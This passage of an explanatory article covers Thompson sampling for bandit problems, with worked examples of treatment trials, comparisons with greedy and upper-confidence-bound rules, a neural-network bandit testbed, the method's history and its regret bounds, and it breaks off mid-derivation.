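# Thompson sampling and why exact posterior sampling is intractable for neural networks

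## Bandit problems, beliefs and regret

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among actions whose results are uncertain. The agent, a person or program, keeps a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, draws one of those possibilities at random, and takes the action that would be best if it were true. William R. Thompson published the idea in 1933. Academics mostly ignored it for decades, until companies such as Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn adopted it for online advertising and similar work (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017). The random draw takes almost no computation when the agent's model of the world is simple. When the model is a neural network, nobody has a practical way to make the draw exactly, so people use substitutes.

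### The bandit problem

Thompson was thinking of medical trials. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, describes a concern that it is cruel to run a trial without changing who gets which drug as the evidence comes in. Suppose a doctor has two treatments for the same illness, A and B, and patients arrive one at a time. The doctor picks a treatment for each patient and sees whether the patient recovers, but never finds out how a patient who received A would have done on B.

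This is a bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and from a two-armed version that psychologists used in the 1950s to study how people learn. A bandit problem has $K$ actions, also called arms, and $T$ rounds. Each action $a$ has an average reward $\mu(a)$, which the agent does not know. In round $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a random reward $r_t$ whose average is $\mu(a_t)$. In the doctor's case the reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, so $\mu(a)$ is the treatment's recovery rate.

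Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, states three assumptions. The agent sees only the reward of the action it chooses, each action's rewards are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, and rewards lie in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. Bandit problems also leave out planning, because a choice doesn't affect which actions are available later or what rewards they give. Problems in which choices have these effects belong to reinforcement learning.

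In a contextual bandit, the agent observes a context at the start of each round, such as a patient's age and test results, and the best action may change with it. The agent has to learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every context, since a treatment that suits young patients may be wrong for old ones. *Quantum-Enhanced Neural Contextual Bandit Algorithms* (2026) describes action $a$ in round $t$ by a list of numbers $x_{t,a}$ and defines the reward as $h(x_{t,a})$ plus random noise, where $h$ is a function the agent does not know.

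### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In a numerical example of the simple version, treatment A is old and known to cure 60% of patients. Treatment B is new, and the doctor believes from laboratory work that it is equally likely to cure 40% or 80%.

That starting belief is the prior. Write $\theta$ for whatever is unknown about the rewards (here, B's recovery rate) and $P(\theta)$ for the prior probability of each value. Write $H$ for the history, the list of actions taken and rewards seen so far. The likelihood $P(H \mid \theta)$ is the probability of seeing those rewards, after those actions, if $\theta$ were the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief after the data:

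$$P(\theta \mid H) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(H \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(H \mid \theta')}$$

The numerator is the score of one candidate value of $\theta$. The denominator is the sum of these scores over all candidates, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. If $\theta$ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral.

Suppose the first patient on B does not recover. That outcome has probability 0.2 if B cures 80% and 0.6 if B cures 40%. The posterior probability of the 80% rate is therefore

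$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25,$$

down from 0.5. The doctor's estimate of B's recovery rate falls from 60% to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

Slivkins proves two facts that matter for computing the posterior. First, the posterior after one round can serve as the prior for the next, so the agent can update on one reward at a time and in principle discard the history. Second, given the prior, the posterior depends only on the actions taken and the rewards observed, not on the rule the agent used to choose those actions. Two doctors with the same prior and the same records should therefore hold the same beliefs, even if one chose treatments more carefully.

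### Trying actions and using them

If the second patient is the last one the doctor will ever see, the doctor should give A, which has an estimated recovery rate of 60% against 50% for B. If another 1,000 patients are coming, the doctor could give B to the next 30, which is nearly always enough to tell a 40% recovery rate from an 80% one, and then settle on the better treatment. Compared with giving everyone A, this test loses about 6 recoveries if B is worse and gains 200 if B is better. At odds of three to one against B, that is an average gain of about 45 recoveries.

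A "greedy" agent, which always takes the action that looks best, can stop collecting the evidence that would correct its mistakes. Once our doctor switches to A, every later patient provides evidence about A, whose rate was already known, and none about B. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that pay off 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agent initially estimates 50% for each. If it tries the 70% action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises above 50%, while the other two estimates stay the same. More tries bring the estimate close to the true 70%, which is still above 50%, so the agent keeps choosing the worst action. In ten thousand simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each, the greedy agent did not always end up on the best action.

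An agent that only experiments also fails, because it keeps giving patients treatments it has already found to be bad. Researchers call experimenting exploration and using what the agent has learned exploitation. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the agent is about each action and how many rounds remain.

### Regret

To compare agents one needs a score. Total reward won't do by itself, since some problems are more generous than others: a doctor with two excellent treatments will cure more people than one with two poor ones, however foolishly the first one chooses. The usual score is regret, the reward lost compared with taking the best action in every round. For one fixed problem $\theta$, with best action $a^*$, it is

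$$R(T,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_\theta(a^*) - \mu_\theta(a_t)\big)\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the luck of the rewards and over any random choices by the agent. The problem itself stays put. This is frequentist regret, and the agent gets a separate score on each possible problem. (In a contextual bandit the comparison is with the best action for that round's context.)

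Bayesian regret averages these scores over the prior:

$$BR(T) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,R(T,\theta)$$

The greedy doctor shows how much they can differ. Suppose the doctor starts with B, since the two treatments look equal at first, and then always gives the one with the higher estimate. If B cures 40%, failures on average push its estimate below 60% within three patients, and the expected total loss stays under 0.6 recoveries however many patients follow. If B cures 80%, there is a 20% chance that the first patient fails to recover, after which the doctor gives A forever and loses an average of 0.2 recoveries per patient. The frequentist regret on that problem is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.2 × $(T-1)$, or 0.04 per patient after the first. Since the prior gives each problem probability one half, the Bayesian regret is at least 0.02 per patient after the first, or about 20 recoveries over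 1,000 patients.

A frequentist regret bound that holds for every problem is stronger than a bound on Bayesian regret, which is an average over the prior. Slivkins notes that a bound for all problems also holds for their average. But a low average doesn't rule out very high regret on a problem to which the prior gives little weight.

The main question about regret is how fast it grows with $T$. Regret divided by $T$ is the average loss per round. If regret is proportional to time, say $0.04T$, the average loss is 0.04 after a hundred rounds and still 0.04 after a million, so the extra experience has not reduced it. *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* writes regret as a sum over the worse actions, multiplying how much worse each one is by the expected number of times the agent takes it. For that sum to grow in proportion to $T$, the agent must keep taking worse actions in a fixed share of rounds,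 on average. This happens when an agent never stops choosing at random, or when, like the greedy doctor, it has a fixed chance of locking on to the wrong action for good. The second agent may have learned something early on, but once locked on, it stops learning which action is best.

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average loss per round, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. For example, regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 10 units over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that, for rewards of 0 or 1, no agent can guarantee slower growth than order $\sqrt{T}$ on every problem, and that some agents achieve that rate.

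### Neural networks and the rewards

With two treatments, the unknown $\theta$ is one or two numbers. When an agent has thousands of possible actions, learning about each one separately would take too many trials, so it must use the result of one action as evidence about similar actions. A neural network is one way to do this.

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, by way of a large set of adjustable constants. It works in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number coming into it by a constant of its own, called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more constant, called a bias. In a ReLU unit (for "rectified linear unit") the result passes on unchanged if it is positive and becomes zero if it is negative. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. For a network with two of them, the whole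 calculation is

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h_1 + b_2),\qquad z = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ the output, the $W$s are tables of weights and the $b$s are lists of biases. People often say "weights" for both. Without the ReLU step the three layers would collapse into a single weighted sum; with it, the network can represent curved and kinked functions. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit the data.

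A neural network can be part of a bandit problem in two ways. It can determine the rewards, so that the true average reward of each action is the output of a network whose weights the agent does not know. Or the agent can use a network to model the rewards, however they are actually produced. For example, *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) tests its neural method on problems whose rewards come from a distance formula and a quadratic formula, so only the agent uses a network. The same is true of practical applications such as medicine, where a network may model which patients recover but does not determine it.

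### A bandit with 1,000 actions

In the running example from here on, a network does both jobs. It comes from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), by a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and goes by the name of the neural bandit. There are 1,000 actions. Each is a list of 100 numbers, drawn at random from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1). The experimenters also draw a random network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each. When the agent picks an action, its 100 numbers go through the network and two numbers $z_0$ and $z_1$ come out. A function called softmax turns these into the probability that the reward is 1:

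$$P(r = 1) = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent sees the reward and chooses again, for 50,000 steps.

The random network comes from *The Neural Testbed*, an earlier benchmark by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) whose own bandit had 50 numbers per action. They divided the two outputs by 0.1 before the softmax, which makes the rewards much less noisy. A difference of 0.5 between the outputs would normally give a 62% chance of reward, but after the division it gives more than 99%.

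The network has 7,702 parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. Each of the 50 units in the first hidden layer has 100 weights and a bias, for 5,050 parameters. Each of the 50 units in the second has 50 weights and a bias, for 2,550. Each of the two outputs also has 50 weights and a bias, for 102.

In 50,000 steps, an agent could try each of the 1,000 actions 50 times, and an agent that treated the actions as unrelated would have to spend much of its time spreading its tries evenly like this. Lattimore and Szepesvári call a bandit problem unstructured when playing one action gives the agent no information about the others. The neural bandit is structured because all 1,000 rewards depend on the same 7,702 numbers, so an agent that models this can rule out actions it has never tried. *Hypermodels for Exploration* (2020) tests an agent that assumes independent actions on a similar network-generated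 problem, and that agent's performance drops quickly as the number of actions increases.

The example is artificial and is meant as a simple, fully controlled test. This helps in studying Thompson sampling because the unknown $\theta$, the list of weights, has a true prior, which is the distribution from which the experimenters draw the network. Osband and colleagues define regret as an average over that draw as well as over the rewards, so it is Bayesian regret. The 2023 experiments average their results over 30 random seeds. An agent that knows the prior starts with a joint belief about 7,702 weights. After 1,000 steps it has seen 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, and a great many different networks would have produced them with about the same probability.

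## The Thompson sampling rule

Many networks are still plausible in the neural bandit, but the agent has to choose one action. In Thompson sampling, it draws one network at random from the posterior and acts for one round as if that network were the true one.

### The algorithm

The agent begins with a prior over $\theta$, the unknown facts about the rewards, and repeats four steps in every round:

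1. Draw one value $\theta'$ at random from the posterior (in the first round, from the prior).
2. Take the action whose average reward is highest if $\theta'$ is true.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule.

The agent then discards $\theta'$ and draws a new one in the next round. In a contextual bandit, it looks at the context before step 2. In the neural bandit, $\theta'$ is a complete set of 7,702 weights, and in step 2 the agent runs all 1,000 actions through the network with those weights and picks the one with the highest probability of reward.

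Take the doctor whose first patient on treatment B did not recover. The posterior gives probability 0.25 to B curing 80% of patients and 0.75 to its curing 40%. One time in four the draw is 80%, which beats A's 60%, and the doctor gives B. Otherwise the doctor gives A. So the next patient receives B with probability 0.25, which is also the probability that B is the better treatment. The two numbers agree in every bandit problem:

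$$P(a_t = a \mid H) = \sum_{\theta' \,:\, a \text{ is best under } \theta'} P(\theta' \mid H) = P(a^* = a \mid H)$$

The agent takes action $a$ exactly when it draws a value of $\theta$ under which $a$ is best, so it takes $a$ with the posterior probability that $a$ is best. This property is called probability matching. (If actions can tie for best, the same tie-breaking rule must determine both which action the agent takes and which action counts as best.) As Chapelle and Li (2011) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, the agent doesn't have to compute this probability, because one random draw of $\theta$ per round is enough.

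Russo and colleagues warn against a common mistake in step 1, drawing a plausible outcome instead of a plausible success rate. Suppose the doctor knows for certain that A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%. The drawn rates are then always 60% and 50%, so every patient gets A. If the doctor instead simulated one patient on each treatment, chose the treatment with the better result, and tossed a coin for ties, the doctor would keep giving B to about 45% of patients.

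### A worked example

Now suppose both treatments are new. A has cured 6 of 10 patients and B has cured 1 of 2. Before the trial, the doctor considered every recovery rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for each treatment, which is called a uniform prior. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule turns this prior into the distribution Beta$(s+1, f+1)$, whose density at $x$ is proportional to $x^s(1-x)^f$ and whose average is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. So the doctor's belief about A is Beta(7,5), with an average of 7/12 (about 58%), and the belief about B is Beta(2,2), with an average of 50%.

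The belief about B is much more spread out. To find the probability that B is better, start with the probability that B's rate exceeds some fixed number $x$. For Beta(2,2) this is $1 - 3x^2 + 2x^3$. Then average over the possible values of A's rate. Under Beta(7,5) the average of $\theta_A^2$ is 14/39 and the average of $\theta_A^3$ is 3/13, so

$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A) = 1 - 3 \cdot \tfrac{14}{39} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{13} = \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 38\%.$$

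A doctor using Thompson sampling gives B to the next patient with that probability. If B succeeds, the belief about B becomes Beta(3,2) and the probability of choosing it rises to 7/13. If B fails, the belief becomes Beta(2,3) and the probability drops to 3/13. The doctor currently expects B to succeed half the time, so the expected probability after the next result is the average of 7/13 and 3/13, which is 5/13. This must equal the current probability, because people can't expect their own beliefs to move in a particular direction.

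### Greedy, random and optimistic choice

A greedy doctor gives A, because A's 58% is higher than B's 50%. The doctor would try B again only if A's rate fell below 50%, which would take three failures in a row from here.

Under an epsilon-greedy rule, the doctor usually gives the treatment that looks best but with a small fixed probability, such as 10%, picks one of the two at random. While A looks better, B gets 5% of patients no matter how much the doctor knows about it. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with success rates near 60% and 40%, and a third only a handful of times, with an expected rate of 40%. Thompson sampling would choose them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy's random picks choose the second action as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the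 third might be better.

A third approach is to be optimistic. An upper confidence bound is the highest average reward that the evidence makes plausible for an action, and the agent takes the action whose bound is highest. In the version that Auer and colleagues popularised in 2002, the bound is

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the action's success rate so far, $N_a$ is the number of tries it has had, and $t$ is the number of rounds. After the 12 patients in our example, the bound is 1.30 for A and 2.08 for B. (A recovery rate can't exceed 1, but with so few patients the formula is very loose.) The doctor therefore gives B with certainty, and would give it to three patients in a row even if none of them recovered.

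The table shows the chance that the next patient receives B, both now and after one more patient on B.

| Rule | Now | If B succeeds | If B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (10% random) | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 38% | 54% | 23% |

The randomness helps when results come in late. If the doctor hears nothing about the next 13 patients until all have been treated, an upper confidence bound assigns all 13 to B, while Thompson sampling assigns about 5 to B and 8 to A. Chapelle and Li simulated a changing pool of 10 items over a million rounds. With immediate feedback, Thompson sampling had a regret of 9,105 and their upper confidence bound had 24,145. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, the regrets were 59,256 and 226,220, so the ratio between them rose from 2.65 to 3.82.

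### One draw for the whole model

In step 2 the agent compares all the actions under the same $\theta'$. Other ways of randomizing the estimates are not always equivalent. For example, a separate random draw for each action is the same as one draw from the whole model when the actions are unrelated, such as A and B above, but not when they share unknowns.

Suppose B comes in ten versions that differ only in their packaging, and the doctor knows it. B still has only one unknown recovery rate, so one draw from the whole model gives all ten versions the same rate, and the patient receives some version of B with probability 5/13, as before. If the doctor instead drew a separate rate from Beta(2,2) for each version, the highest of the ten would usually be large, and some version of B would beat A about 94% of the time. The difference in packaging would then lead the doctor to test B far more often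 than the evidence warrants.

The neural bandit has the same structure, though it is less obvious. The predicted rewards of actions that the sampled weights treat alike rise or fall together, so taking the best action under those weights tests one plausible hypothesis about the rewards of all actions.

Russo and colleagues show the effect with a commuter who wants to learn the fastest way to work on a map with 184,756 possible routes. After each trip, the commuter sees the time spent on every road segment of the route taken. Thompson sampling draws a travel time for each segment and takes the fastest route under those times. The route goes through segments that might be fast and avoids those the commuter already knows to be slow. An epsilon-greedy commuter occasionally takes a random route, and most of its segments are probably not worth exploring. Over ten thousand simulations, Thompson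 sampling quickly came close to the best possible travel time, while epsilon-greedy choice learned far more slowly. In a variant, weather and traffic slow many segments on the same day. A commuter who treated those delays as unrelated did substantially worse than one who modelled the connection.

Optimistic algorithms also have trouble when each action is a combination of items. In another simulation from the same tutorial, a website shows each visitor 100 items out of 1,000, and the visitor clicks on the first attractive one. The upper confidence bound agent scored every item on the list at its highest plausible appeal, but it is very unlikely that all of them are that appealing at once. Its regret over 20,000 rounds was 1,223, against 72 for Thompson sampling. Tuning the amount of optimism to this exact problem reduced its regret to 115. But in a smaller version with 50 items and lists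 of 10, the tuned agent did better, with a regret of 160 against 183 for Thompson sampling.

### Why it is a heuristic

The agent follows the four steps without considering what it will learn from an action or how many rounds remain in which to use that knowledge. A Bayes-optimal agent, one that earns the most reward on average under the prior, has to consider both.

In principle it can find its plan by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. For the doctor with A at Beta(7,5) and B at Beta(2,2), A is the right choice if one patient remains. A is also right if two remain. Giving A twice cures 2 × 7/12, or 1.17 patients on average. Giving B first cures 0.5, and then the doctor gives the second patient B after a success (60% chance of a cure) or A after a failure (58%), for a total of 1.09. With enough patients left, trying B becomes worthwhile. Even the crude plan of trying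 B once and then sticking with whichever treatment looks better cures as many patients on average as always giving A when ten more patients follow the test.

The full calculation needs the best choice for every set of results the doctor might have. With two treatments, 1,000 patients and yes-or-no outcomes, there are about 42 billion such sets. With ten treatments there are more than $10^{41}$. For this reason, *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) says that computing the Bayes-optimal policy, or even storing it, is generally infeasible.

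John Gittins showed in 1979 that an agent can compute a number for each action, its Gittins index, from that action's record alone, and that taking the action with the highest index is exactly optimal. This holds when the rounds never end, rewards shrink in value by a constant factor from each round to the next, and the result of one action is not evidence about the others. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, recall a 1974 result by Rothschild that such agents eventually settle on one action for good, with some chance that it is the wrong one. That is sensible for an agent that values later rewards less, since further learning eventually adds too little to justify exploring. But ordinary regret counts every round equally, so it can grow in proportion to $T$. The index rule is also not optimal in general for the neural bandit, where the result of one action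 is evidence about others.

To see how much Thompson sampling gives up by not planning, Qu and colleagues changed the goal to one that dynamic programming handles more easily. Their agent minimises the sum of each future round's squared expected regret. With one known and one unknown action, the best choice has a simple formula. Suppose a doctor knows that A cures 60% of patients and thinks B is equally likely to cure 40% or 80%. Under the formula, the first patient always gets B, because both treatments have the same expected cure rate and only B's result would give the doctor new information. Thompson sampling gives the first patient B with probability 1/2. If the first patient gets B and doesn't recover, the next patient gets B with probability 1/2 under the formula and 1/4 under Thompson sampling.

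Thompson sampling can explore too little, but it can also explore too much. Qu and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The agent knows almost exactly that the first has an average reward of about −1. The second has an expected reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 10, so it is better on current evidence and is also the only one worth learning about. But there is a 42% chance that its true average is below −1, so Thompson sampling takes the known, worse action 42% of the time.

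With two actions, yes-or-no outcomes and uniform priors, the planning agent had 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. This is a sizeable gap on a problem where Thompson sampling ought to perform best. But Qu and colleagues needed a table of possible beliefs to compute the plan, and they left larger problems to future work.

### Where it does badly

Thompson sampling does worst when the most informative action can't be the best one. Russo and Van Roy construct a problem in which one ordinary action always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the best action, so trying it once identifies the best action. For example, a reward of 1/74 means that action 37 is best. Since the extra action never gives more than 1/2, it has zero probability of being best, and a Thompson sampling agent never takes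 it. With 1,000 ordinary actions, the agent tries them one at a time and fails about 500 times on average. An agent that starts with the extra action loses less than one unit of reward in total.

That example is contrived, as its inventors admit, but they give two that are less so. One amounts to an investor who can divide a budget equally among any of 1,024 projects. Only one project pays out, in proportion to the money it receives. Thompson sampling always puts the whole budget into a single project, because that would be best if the investor knew which one paid out, and it may need about a thousand rounds to find the right one. Splitting the budget among half of the remaining candidates earns just as much on average and halves the list each round, so ten rounds are enough. In the other example, a shop fills a page with products for a customer of unknown type. Thompson sampling fills the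 whole page with products for one type, although a mixed page would test many types at once.

Upper confidence bounds fail on all of these problems for the same reason. Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses actions to minimise the squared expected regret divided by the expected information gain about which action is best. It solves all three examples quickly, but the information term can take a lot of computation.

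A short horizon is a more ordinary difficulty. If our doctor has one patient left, Thompson sampling still gives that patient B with probability 5/13, although no one will use the result. The expected loss is 5/13 × 1/12, or about 0.03 recoveries. The loss is small with two treatments but becomes serious when there are many actions and a lot of them are nearly as good as the best. Suppose there are 1,000 actions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that about 100 of them have rates above 90%. An agent with 100 rounds should find one of those and stay with it. One simple rule is to drop an action as soon as it fails and keep the first one that succeeds five times in a row. The agent finds an action to keep after about 14 rounds on average. That action has an expected success rate of 6/7, and the agent collects more than 80 successes in all, on average.

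Thompson sampling gets about 50. With hundreds of untested actions, at least one sampled value is nearly always close to 1, so the agent tries something new in most rounds, and a new action succeeds half the time. Even if the agent knew that one action succeeds 90% of the time, it would choose that action less than half the time while at least seven untested ones remained. The search is worthwhile given enough rounds, but Russo and colleagues advise against Thompson sampling when there isn't time to try every action. They mention a variant, satisficing Thompson sampling, that looks for an action close enough to the best.

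### From 1933 to 2011

The idea first appeared in Thompson (1933), *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, published in *Biometrika*. The title describes the calculation for A and B above. In a follow-up, Thompson (1935), *On the Theory of Apportionment*, he explained that he wanted the use of each treatment to grow with the probability $P$ that it is the better one, rather than treating both alike up to a certain point and then dropping one entirely.

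Thompson's rule gives each treatment a share of patients equal to its probability of being better. The doctor can make two mistakes, giving the first treatment when the second is better and the reverse. With these shares, both mistakes have probability $P(1-P)$, and Thompson showed that no other shares make them equal under his scheme. In our example, the next patient's chance of getting the worse treatment is 2 × 8/13 × 5/13, or 47%. With a greedy doctor it is only 38%, so a doctor who follows Thompson's rule accepts a higher risk for the next patient for the sake of later ones.

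In 1935 Thompson had no computer to draw from a Beta distribution, so he built a machine from the lid of a cardboard box, bent into a triangle, and some steel balls, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. For the data in our example, the box would hold 11 bright balls (A's 10 patients plus one) and 3 dull ones (B's 2 patients plus one). The experimenter shakes the box, lets the balls line up, and reads from the left, giving A if 5 bright balls (A's failures plus one) appear before 2 dull ones (B's failures plus one). This happens with probability exactly 8/13, so nobody has to calculate that number to make the choice.

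Thompson tested the box on made-up treatments. In four runs of 40 trials, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, and the one that always failed received 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials. When the failure rates were 1/2 and 1/4, the worse treatment received 10 and 13 trials out of 100. Even in these small experiments, the allocation shifted towards the better treatment. He also proposed a formula for three or more treatments, based on comparing them in pairs, but conceded that it did not give the probability that a treatment is the best. Drawing one success rate for each treatment from its posterior and choosing the treatment with the highest draw selects each treatment with that probability.

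The rule then received little attention for most of a century, although other researchers rediscovered it several times. The field developed around regret, which Lai and Robbins introduced in 1985, and upper confidence bounds. Chapelle and Li still found Thompson sampling "surprisingly unpopular" in 2011, but their experiments and a 2010 paper by Steven Scott made it more popular.

In the simulations, with 10 or 100 actions, Thompson sampling had less regret than upper confidence bounds, and its regret grew at close to the slowest rate that Lai and Robbins had proved possible. Chapelle and Li also tested it on choosing advertisements, using real web pages and a pool of 66,373 real ads but simulated clicks. Thompson sampling lost 3.8% relative to the best choices, against 4.1% for the best setting of an upper confidence bound method, 5.0% for greedy choice and 32% for random choice. Halving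 the posterior's standard deviations reduced Thompson sampling's loss to 3.7%. The margins over the other learning methods are modest, and the clicks came from the same kind of model that the agents used, which probably improved all of their results. Chapelle and Li also approximated the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, so the draws were not exact posterior samples.

They suspected that the rule had been neglected because there was little theory about it. Only two papers had tried to analyse it, and they had shown only that it converges in the long run. Agrawal and Goyal published regret bounds in 2012 and 2013.

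The rule is now a routine choice. *Ballad* (2026) uses it to decide which language model should write the next candidate heuristic for a hard computing problem. The system samples from each model's posterior over its average reward and picks the model with the largest sample. It assumes rewards are normally distributed, although they can't be negative, because this gives the posterior a simple formula.

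## Regret guarantees when the posterior is exact

Within two years of Chapelle and Li's paper, researchers had proved that Thompson sampling's regret on simple bandit problems grows about as slowly as any algorithm's can. These proofs all assume that the agent samples exactly from its posterior. Some also assume that the prior is correct, which matters a good deal when actions share unknown parameters.

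### The Lai-Robbins bound

Suppose a doctor has two new treatments that cure 60% and 40% of patients, and knows neither rate. The doctor must give some patients the worse treatment to find out which it is. In 1985 Lai and Robbins worked out how many. Their result covers agents whose regret on every problem eventually grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. (Some such condition is necessary, because a doctor who always gives the first treatment has no regret when it happens to be the better one.) Let $N_a(T)$ be the number of times the agent takes a worse action $a$ in $T$ rounds. For yes-or-no rewards and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, every large enough $T$ satisfies

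$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\;\ge\;(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a),\mu(a^*))},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big)+(1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ is the average evidence that one trial of an action with success rate $p$ gives against the hypothesis that its rate is $q$. For 40% and 60% it is 0.081, so the worse treatment must go to about $12.3 \ln T$ patients. That is 85 of the first 1,000 patients, which means 17 fewer recoveries, and 170 of the first million. If the worse treatment cures 50%, the two are harder to tell apart, so it must go to 338 of the first 1,000 patients, which means 34 fewer recoveries. The figures for 1,000 patients are only rough because the bound describes the limit of large $T$.

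Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that the rule attains this bound when rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent starts with a uniform prior on each success rate. For every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$R(T,\theta)\le(1+\epsilon)\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\big(\mu(a^*)-\mu(a)\big)\,(\ln T+\ln\ln T)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu(a),\mu(a^*))}+C,$$

where $C$ depends on $\epsilon$ and the problem but not on $T$. This is a frequentist guarantee. The uniform prior is only the agent's starting point, and the true rates can be anything.

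The usual proof for upper confidence bounds doesn't carry over to Thompson sampling. It requires that the best action's bound rarely fall below its true average, but even a well-informed Thompson sampling agent draws a value below the true average about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues instead show that the agent can't neglect the best action for long. If there are two actions and the agent takes only the worse one for a long stretch, its belief about that action narrows around the true, lower average during the first half. To keep choosing it through the second half, the agent would have to draw a low value for the best action every time, which is very unlikely.

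Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved the same bound with a simpler argument. They choose a threshold $y$ between the success rates of a worse action and the best one, and let $p$ be the probability that the draw for the best action exceeds $y$ in the current round. In rounds where the draw for the worse action is below $y$ but beats the draws for all the other worse actions, the agent takes the best action whenever that action's draw exceeds $y$, and can take the worse one only when it doesn't. The probability of taking the worse action in such a round is therefore at most $(1-p)/p$ times the probability of taking the best one. This factor shrinks exponentially as the agent gains experience with the best action. The remaining mistakes happen while the belief about the worse action is still wide enough to produce draws above $y$, which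 lasts for about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}$ tries of that action.

The proofs cover rewards of 0 or 1, but Slivkins gives a simple extension to any reward between them. On receiving a reward of 0.7, the agent flips a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and records a success for heads or a failure for tails.

### Bounds that hold for every problem

The logarithmic bound is no use when two actions are nearly equal. For success rates of 51% and 50%, the formula implies that 34,500 of the first 1,000 patients get the worse treatment, which is impossible. The expected loss over those patients can't exceed 10 recoveries, because each mistake lowers the chance of recovery by only 0.01.

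Splitting the actions at a margin $\delta$ gives a bound that holds for every problem. Actions within $\delta$ of the best add at most $\delta T$ regret in total. Each of the others adds at most about $\ln T/\delta$, since $\mathrm{kl}$ is at least twice the squared gap, so together they add at most about $K \ln T/\delta$. With $\delta=\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$, both parts are of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. A rigorous proof must also show that the constant $C$ doesn't grow too fast as the gap shrinks. An earlier bound by Agrawal and Goyal was only of order $T^{2/3}$ because its constant grew too fast, but their later argument gives order $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ for uniform priors. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem.

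Agrawal and Goyal later analysed a version in which the agent draws each action's value from a Gaussian centred on its average reward so far, with variance equal to one divided by the number of times it has tried that action. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, which improves on their earlier bound when there are fewer actions than rounds. The rewards must lie in a fixed range but need not be Gaussian. Agrawal and Goyal also found problems on which this version has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, so no better proof could remove the factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

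Regret bounds stated only by their order leave out constants, which can be enormous. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits*, found that the logarithmic bound in the Gaussian proof had a leading constant of about $1.8\times10^{30}$. It came from the factor $1/p$, because the proof allowed for an average of about $e^{64}$ draws before the best action received a good one. Hu and colleagues showed that 29 are enough and reduced the leading constant to 1,270. Even so, with a gap of 0.2 between two actions, their bound exceeds the loss from taking the worse action every time until about round 300,000. Thompson sampling does far better than this in simulations, so the bound is loose.

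### The information-ratio proof

These results treat each action as a separate unknown. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives a short proof of a Bayesian regret bound that holds for any prior, including priors that link the actions. Because the bound is on Bayesian regret, it assumes that the problem is drawn from the agent's prior. It also assumes finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

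The idea is that the agent can lose a lot in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot about which action is best. The measure of what there is to learn is entropy,

$$H^*=-\sum_a P(a^*=a)\ln P(a^*=a),$$

which is zero when the agent knows the best action and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ actions are equally likely to be best. (The star keeps it apart from the history $H$.) Let $I_t$ be the amount by which the agent expects this entropy to fall in round $t$. The information ratio is

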